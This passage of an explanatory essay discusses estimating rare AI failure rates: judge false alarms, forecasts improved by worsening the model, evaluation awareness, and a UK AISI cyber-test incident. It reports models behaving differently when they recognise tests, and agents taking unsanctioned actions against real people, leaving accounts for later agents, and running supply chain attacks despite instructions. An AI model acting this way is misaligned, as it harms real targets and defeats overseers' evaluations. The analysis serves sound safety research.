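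A model's failures can become easier to predict because the model has become worse. If a forecast underestimates the risk, raising the risk on the test prompts makes the forecast more accurate. In an early version without safeguards, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method blocks changes that would directly raise a prompt's risk.

A gentler version, designed to change the model as little as possible, also worked on the toxic messages. It reduced the squared error by a factor of about 3 and improved the forecast in 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. This is encouraging, but the largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and the language-model experiments measured only the first word or word fragment of a reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from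 a trained model and found no leaks, which puts the leak rate for those prompts below about 0.04%. The method also needs a deployment-sized set of prompts to train on, so it is most useful to developers who expect to make many forecasts from small tests.

### False alarms by the judge

With thousands of replies per question, another AI model usually decides which ones are failures. When failures are rare, its false alarms can far outnumber them, as with the imperfect proof checker. Suppose one reply in a million is a failure, and the judge wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000. It will flag about 101 replies per million, so the estimated failure rate will be about 100 times too high. A judge that instead missed half of the real failures would only halve the estimate.

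False alarms could also inflate Angell and colleagues' results, which are based on 10,000 replies per request. If a judge wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of requests even if no reply was harmful. The judge seems to have done better than that with Olmo-3-7B, since it flagged replies to only 17.9% of requests. If false alarms were equally likely for every request, their rate was at most about 1 in 50,000 replies, which could explain no more than 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. But the judge may have made more mistakes with some models than with others.

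The close match between importance sampling and direct sampling doesn't show that the judge was accurate, because both used the same judge. When few replies are flagged, people can read them to remove false alarms. Finding the failures that a judge missed is much harder. What counts as flattery is also debatable. Angell and colleagues' judge rated each reply from 0 to 100, and they set the cutoff at 50.

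### Models that recognize a test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use. UK AISI uses the term "evaluation awareness" for when a model recognizes a test and therefore behaves differently. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that rates of evaluation awareness were significant and that the model didn't always mention it in its written reasoning. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests of the earlier Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs that the model had privately considered whether it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

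How much test awareness distorts an estimated failure rate depends on how often the model recognizes the test and what it does then. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 real uses but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 29% of tests, the measured failure rate will be 29% too low, a small error next to the other uncertainties. If it recognizes 99% of them, the measured rate will be 1 in 100,000, a hundred times too low. Neither a bigger test nor extrapolating a straight line from the highest scores will correct this. The 29% is also an average, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that awareness was especially common in tests of resistance to shutdown and of highly autonomous work, where a wrong estimate could do the most harm.

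Recognizing a test could also make a model behave worse, if it decides that its actions there have no real consequences. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting in a security exercise were simulated. But it also frequently attacked when, if asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can still do real harm. But we can't tell from these findings how often the behavior would occur in ordinary use.

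### Ten runs out of 122

The exercise that led to that investigation shows how much a failure rate depends on the test conditions. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity task with seven models. In 10 runs (8%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet.

The 8% figure doesn't show how often AI agents do this in general, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings.

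The 8% figure is a poor description even of the models in the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
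| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4% to 14% |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run, the same behavior would have produced about 26 such runs instead of 10. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because they assume the runs were independent, but one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Later tests gave very different rates. Anthropic restarted one of the Mythos 5 runs many times from a chosen point in the transcript, and the model began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This is compatible with the 21%, since most runs may never reach such a point. In separate simulated tests by AISI, GPT-6 Astra completed software supply chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according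 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Those rates are for a different failure in a different environment, so they don't establish whether the behavior has become more common since July.

Measuring how often a model fails in ordinary use requires data from ordinary use. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release by estimating failure probabilities for the queries users send. A developer could then see the highest probabilities rising and step in before a serious failure. New kinds of query would enter the estimate as soon as people began to send them. Because the model would already be in use, it would be safer to start with a small group of users, as Waymo did with its first driverless cars.
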